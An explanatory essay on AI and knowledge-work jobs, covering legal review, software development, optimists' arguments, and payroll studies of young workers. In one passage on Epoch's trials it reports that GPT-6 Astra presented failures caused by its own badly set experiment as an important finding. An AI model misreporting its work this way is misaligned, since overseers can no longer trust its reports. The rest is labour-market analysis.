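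The contract reviewers' losses are much harder to see. Most of them in the United States hold a law degree, and many have a licence, so official statistics tend to count them as lawyers. If 5,000 of them lost their projects while firms hired 5,000 graduates for other work, the total number of lawyers would not change. Employment figures for the whole profession therefore can't confirm or rule out a concentrated loss among reviewers.

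Language models also affect later links in the chain, including legal research and drafting. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano lists drafting a routine contract clause, a junior lawyer's task, among those that AI is starting to do without a person. Juniors have traditionally accepted dull work in exchange for training, and if that work becomes worthless, they have nothing to offer in return. The software also suits experienced lawyers better. Autor and Manyika point out that novices struggle to spot its errors, and that checking every suggestion can use up the time it saves. Courts have fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented, so a licensed lawyer has to check the output, and a partner can often do that faster than a beginner.

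Hiring figures do not yet show a collapse. About 93 per cent of Americans who finished law school in 2024 had jobs ten months later, the highest share the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. But those graduates found work before today's models existed. Large firms also often choose recruits two years ahead, so a firm that decided in 2026 to train fewer juniors would still be taking on people it had chosen earlier.

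Paralegals, who prepare documents and research for lawyers, have a weaker outlook. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 376,000 of them in 2024. It now expects almost no growth in their number over a decade, though a few years earlier it expected 14 per cent. These forecasts don't measure jobs already lost, but they fit the idea that cheaper legal work benefits the person who signs it more than the people who prepare it.

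### Software from specification to maintenance

A change to a computer program goes through several links. Someone decides what the program should do (the specification), and someone writes the code. Another developer usually reviews it, the team tests and releases it, and people then maintain it by fixing faults and adapting it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that AI now writes most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also said that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. That figure includes every change in which a person took part, whether for five minutes or five days, so it is not a measure of how many developers the company needs.

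Suppose a team of ten developers works 400 hours a week, and each change takes ten hours: one for the specification, five for coding, two for review, and two for release and later repairs. The team finishes 40 changes a week. If AI does all the coding, each change takes five hours and the team can finish 80, but review takes 160 hours a week instead of 80. If the company still wants only 40 changes a week, it needs five developers. If AI-written code takes four hours per change to review instead of two, the full team finishes about 57 changes a week.

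The developers in this example do every link, so they share the loss or gain. Some people in the industry have narrower jobs, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics partly separates them. It calls people who mainly write code to someone else's design "computer programmers" and people who design the software "software developers". The table gives the Bureau's rounded counts for 2024 and the changes it expected by 2034.

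| Occupation | Workers, 2024 | Expected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1.7 million | +16% |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 200,000 | +10% |
| Computer support specialists | 880,000 | −3% |
| Computer programmers | 120,000 | −6% |

More than 500,000 Americans worked as programmers in 2000. That number has since fallen by over three quarters, while the number of developers has grown enormously. Most of the decline came before language models could write useful code, as companies sent routine coding to cheaper countries and many employers began calling their programmers developers. The counts don't show how many people with only the narrow job lost out as the industry grew, because they cannot separate programmers who left the industry from those who kept the same job under a new title and lost nothing.

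The forecasts also rest on data from 2024, when AI wrote much less code than it does now, so the growth they predict for developers may be too high. AI could create more or less work for testers, because it can write tests but also produces more code that needs testing. Support specialists are more exposed, since much of their work is answering questions that users ask repeatedly.

Developers' exposure varies with age as well as job title. Beginners often start with small, well-specified changes, the part of the job that AI does best, while experienced developers spend more time on design and review. This fits the losses among young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records. A company that lets AI make the small changes may save money for several years before it runs short of people who know its programs well enough to maintain them.

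## Whether knowledge work is as flexible as optimists claim

Radiologists have so far kept their work, while many translators have lost theirs. Optimists about AI expect most knowledge workers to fare like radiologists. They argue that when software takes over part of the work, people will move to the parts it cannot do, and those parts will become more valuable.

### The optimists' argument

The economist Benjamin Jones makes the optimistic case in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). (He is not the Stanford economist behind the weak-link model, though their reasoning is similar.) In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers were in farming. Machines have since taken over most of that work, and the share is now below 2 per cent. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and labour still receives about two thirds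 of national income.

Corn sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need many people. Spending moved to these bottlenecks because machines had made harvesting so cheap. Jones concludes that workers should hope AI is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over.

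Suppose software replaces all 40 of the guidebook publisher's translators, and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.5. If the software costs 10% less than the translators did, the price of a guidebook falls from 100 to 96 and the other links gain about 4 jobs. If the software costs almost nothing, the price falls to 60 and the other links gain 69 jobs.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point about single jobs. Gans quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job", and takes him to mean that the remaining tenth could expand to fill the day. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes his earlier warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The two statements are compatible if current workers keep the remaining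 tenth and employers stop hiring beginners.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, drew a related conclusion from Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model: "the share of labor is unlikely to collapse". Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers, and it can hold steady while many of them lose out. If the publisher replaced its 40 translators with 40 equally well-paid designers, the share of its costs that went to workers would not change.

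The optimists' argument should reassure workers whose link AI takes over only if people still do some of the other links and these workers can move to them. Customers must also buy enough more of the product to create jobs for them, and all of this must happen before the old work disappears.

Benjamin Jones warns that AI only slightly better than people could leave workers worse off, and that rapid job loss could overwhelm them. Tawil calls economists such as David Autor conditional optimists in this sense. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

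### Links that people keep

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

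The next month Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent.

Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November the models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October result if an employee had submitted it.

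This is good evidence that people still have to do some links in this kind of work, but it is weaker than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A trial that drops tasks once models master them will keep showing that models fail. The best average also rose by 17 points in a month, if the two rounds are comparable. However, the requirements that models miss may be the hard ones, so a score of 82 per cent could leave a person with more than 18 per cent of the work.

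Epoch also holds models to a high standard, but two Claude models reached the level it expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. An institute that buys such analysis from outside could stop doing so while its own researchers kept their jobs. Other buyers accept less than either standard, as some television companies do with subtitles.

Models score far higher on tests with different tasks. Tawil describes GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built from 44 occupations. Expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, with a professional's on 220 of these tasks, and rated the model's at least as good 83 per cent of the time. The professionals who wrote the tasks had already decided what to ask for, whereas Epoch's tasks required the models to gather much of the context themselves. Finding out what needs doing may therefore be one of the last links to be automated.

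The optimists' hopes also conflict in knowledge work. Jones wants AI to be vastly better than people at the tasks it takes over, so that prices collapse, but software good enough to translate a guidebook for almost nothing can probably edit one too. He answers that progress will be uneven. His examples of work that resists automation, such as stocking shelves, fixing a lorry's flat tyre and changing hospital bedsheets, are convincing, but most of them are not knowledge work.

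### Moving to the remaining links

A displaced office worker may be unwilling or unable to do the work still left to people. Jones concedes that the new job may be worse, especially for someone who was very good at the old one. Even within an occupation, the remaining work may suit fewer people, as happened when computers took over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping.

The need for experience also limits this flexibility. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, acquired through practice and mentoring. In American payroll data, employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. If AI takes over the codified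 part, the remaining work requires experience that beginners used to gain in jobs they can no longer get.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of their earnings, hours and occupations.

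Of workers who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they spent the time saved on other tasks in their job. About 8 per cent had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, and the share was 17 per cent where employers promoted chatbots. Chatbot users were also more likely than comparable non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared. Earnings for those who had changed grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed workers.

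However, these people moved by choice, unlike displaced workers, so the Danish records show only that some knowledge workers are flexible when they move voluntarily. Someone who takes up a new tool early and then finds a better job may simply be more ambitious than a colleague who did neither. The movers also went most often into IT support and clerical work, which software is becoming able to do.

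American evidence suggests that flexibility depends on how AI's capabilities are spread across a worker's tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), by Menaka Hampole and co-authors, uses data from 2010 to 2023 and finds that demand for workers falls as the average exposure of their tasks to AI rises. For the same average exposure, however, demand is higher when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers shift their effort to the others. A worker with ten equal tasks is therefore better placed if AI can do five of them completely than if it can do half of each.

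A literary translator, whose tasks are nearly all exposed to AI, has little other work to shift to. Hampole and co-authors found that overall employment barely changed, because firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people. Most of their data predate chatbots, so this may have changed since.

### Selling enough more

In Amodei's example, software does 90 per cent of the hours in a job for almost nothing. If wages are the only other cost and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price falls to a tenth of its old level, and sales have to rise tenfold to keep everyone busy. That happens only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is at least 1. At 0.8, sales rise to 6.3 times their old level, which keeps 63 of every 100 workers. At 0.5, there is work for 32.

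Workers could use the time that automation frees to improve the service, and a better service may attract people who used to go without it. Optimists also think that demand for many services is far from satisfied. Tawil quotes Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless", but doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

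Past automation has sometimes led firms to expand. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and raised their employment by 23 per cent, because they used the machines to make new products and reach new customers. But these firms may already have been planning to grow, and the 23 per cent figure excludes competitors that lost customers to them.

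Employment in occupations exposed to AI has not collapsed in the American economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyse ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Johnston and Makridis, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), used data up to 2024 and found that more exposed sectors had gained jobs.

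*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that workers in highly exposed occupations earned more after ChatGPT's release, relative to those in less exposed ones. Optimists predict this, but average earnings can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If an occupation has 80 experienced workers earning 100 and 20 beginners earning 50, average pay is 90. If employers halve the number of beginners, the average rises to 94 without anybody getting a pay rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable adjustment in base pay, so strong demand for the remaining workers has not clearly pushed up their wages.

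### Moving in time

Farming is a reassuring example partly because the change was so slow. If farming's share of American workers fell from 85 per cent to 2 per cent over about 230 years, it shrank by an average of 1.6 per cent a year. It shrank much faster in some decades, but at the average pace most of the adjustment could come from farmers' children choosing other work.

Benjamin Jones himself gives an example of automation harming workers. In England, threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter work, and in 1830 the labourers rioted and broke the machines. There were few or no riots in areas with more alternative jobs.

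Workers can also enter a field too late. ThePrint cites the economist Richard Freeman's 1970s research on engineers, which found that when demand raised their pay, students poured into engineering courses. By the time they graduated, there were too many engineers and pay was falling, which discouraged the next students. AI tutoring could shorten the delay, but it could also bring in more people at once. As one way governments can help, ThePrint suggests reviving an American wage insurance scheme, this time for people early in their careers. The original scheme raised the earnings of re-employed workers over 50 by about a quarter.

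Optimists reply that the old work is disappearing slowly too. Tawil notes that factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity because owners had to redesign them. ThePrint reports that Google's study found people using AI in more than two thirds of occupations, but for only about 20 per cent of their tasks. AI completed a whole task in under a tenth of the interactions. Such figures date quickly, but they help explain why unemployment has stayed low.

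Young workers are the exception in the payroll data. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19 per cent gap, because 89 is 81 per cent of 110. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

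Interest rates could explain a gap like this. They rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding various other characteristics equal. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed.

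| Characteristics held equal | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| none | −17.9 | ±7 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| work from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±10 |
| all three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after they had peaked. Education matters much more. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap is half as large and could be due to chance. This may be because the market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may do best at what degrees teach, in which case comparing occupations with similar education levels removes part of AI's own effect. A similar divergence appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation but does not settle the matter.

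The decline is also hard to trace to a single starting date. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs were back at roughly their earlier relative position, so their later decline is more than a return to normal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes a similar problem with a study by Tucker, which found that exposed industries hired fewer young people straight after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of that decline may have begun earlier.

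The strongest sign that AI contributes to the job losses is how they vary by occupation and age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks to AI was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and the effect shrank with age. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people worked with AI more. Higher interest rates would not produce that pattern. Still, the researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

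### How careful studies can disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent two years on. They also found the same decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots had not cut young staff any more than firms that had not.

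Part of the difference may be timing, since the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American gap has widened since. Part may come from how researchers identify adopters. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring inside American firms that adopted AI. They inferred adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills, which may pick out firms that are building AI into their products or operations. Humlum and Vestergaard identified adopters by asking workers. Workers in many of their comparison workplaces also used AI, since about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to encourage it.

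A comparison between firms can also miss losses that one firm's use of AI causes at another. Suppose a publisher adopts translation software and stops ordering from an agency. The publisher keeps its own staff, so it looks like an adopter that cut no jobs. The agency's translators lose work whether or not the agency uses chatbots, so comparing agencies that use them with agencies that do not would not reveal the loss either.

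Averages also hide concentrated losses. If 3 of every 100 chatbot users lost half their earnings and nothing happened to the others, average earnings would fall by 1.5 per cent, which the Danish study could not distinguish from no effect. That study's 11 occupations do not include translators, and its employment register covers only employees. The American payroll sample covers only full-time employees. Both studies largely miss freelance subtitlers and illustrators, who do a single link in a production chain and have lost work.

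The studies also count different kinds of loss. Suppose a company has 100 junior employees, and 30% of them leave or move up each year. If it hires 30 replacements a year, the number stays the same. If it hires 26, it has 96 juniors after one year and about 90 after four, without dismissing anyone. A study that followed the existing employees would find no harm, even though a tenth of the junior jobs had disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in payroll records. Fewer young people were leaving exposed jobs than before, but hiring had fallen even more.

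That does not rule out dismissals elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

Relative gaps can also sound worse than they are. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* compares young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. It finds a gap of 12 or 13 per cent in the main national household survey, yet the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. A gap of that size could arise without either group losing jobs, if young people's employment stayed flat in exposed jobs and grew 5 per cent in other jobs, while older workers' employment grew 8 per cent in exposed jobs and stayed flat in others. Young people would then have missed the growth in exposed jobs.

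Taken together, the studies favour the optimists' view of workers whose jobs already include several kinds of task. They are much less reassuring about beginners, and they offer almost no evidence about people who sell a single link in a production chain.

### Whose flexibility it is

Optimists who call knowledge work flexible can mean three things. A worker is flexible if they can move to another task or job that pays about as well. A firm is flexible if it can keep producing after its costs and methods change. A chain is flexible if customers still get the product, whoever makes it. American farming was a very flexible chain, since it kept feeding the country after nearly all its workers had left.

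Firms can adapt by keeping their workers or by replacing them. Gans describes a hospital where radiologists read images and advise other doctors. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital can teach its radiologists to supervise the AI, or it can leave them the advisory work and hire a specialist to supervise the software. The hospital copes either way, but a radiologist who dislikes talking to colleagues or is poor at it does well only if retrained.

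Benjamin Jones opens his essay with a blunter example, Jack Dorsey's announcement in February 2026 that his payments company, Block, would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. Companies may have other motives for such announcements, since investors would rather hear about AI than about past overhiring. But if Dorsey was right, Block adapted to AI within weeks, while more than 4,000 people had only begun adjusting to the loss of their jobs.

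The features that make a firm flexible often make its workers less secure. A publisher that can buy translation separately can switch to software without reorganising anything else. A hospital that depends on its radiologists for several connected tasks has to work around them, which slows the hospital down and protects the radiologists. For a similar reason, AT&T could not replace its telephone operators for decades. Where AI spreads easily through knowledge work, it may do so because the production chain has already split the work into tasks that buyers can order separately.
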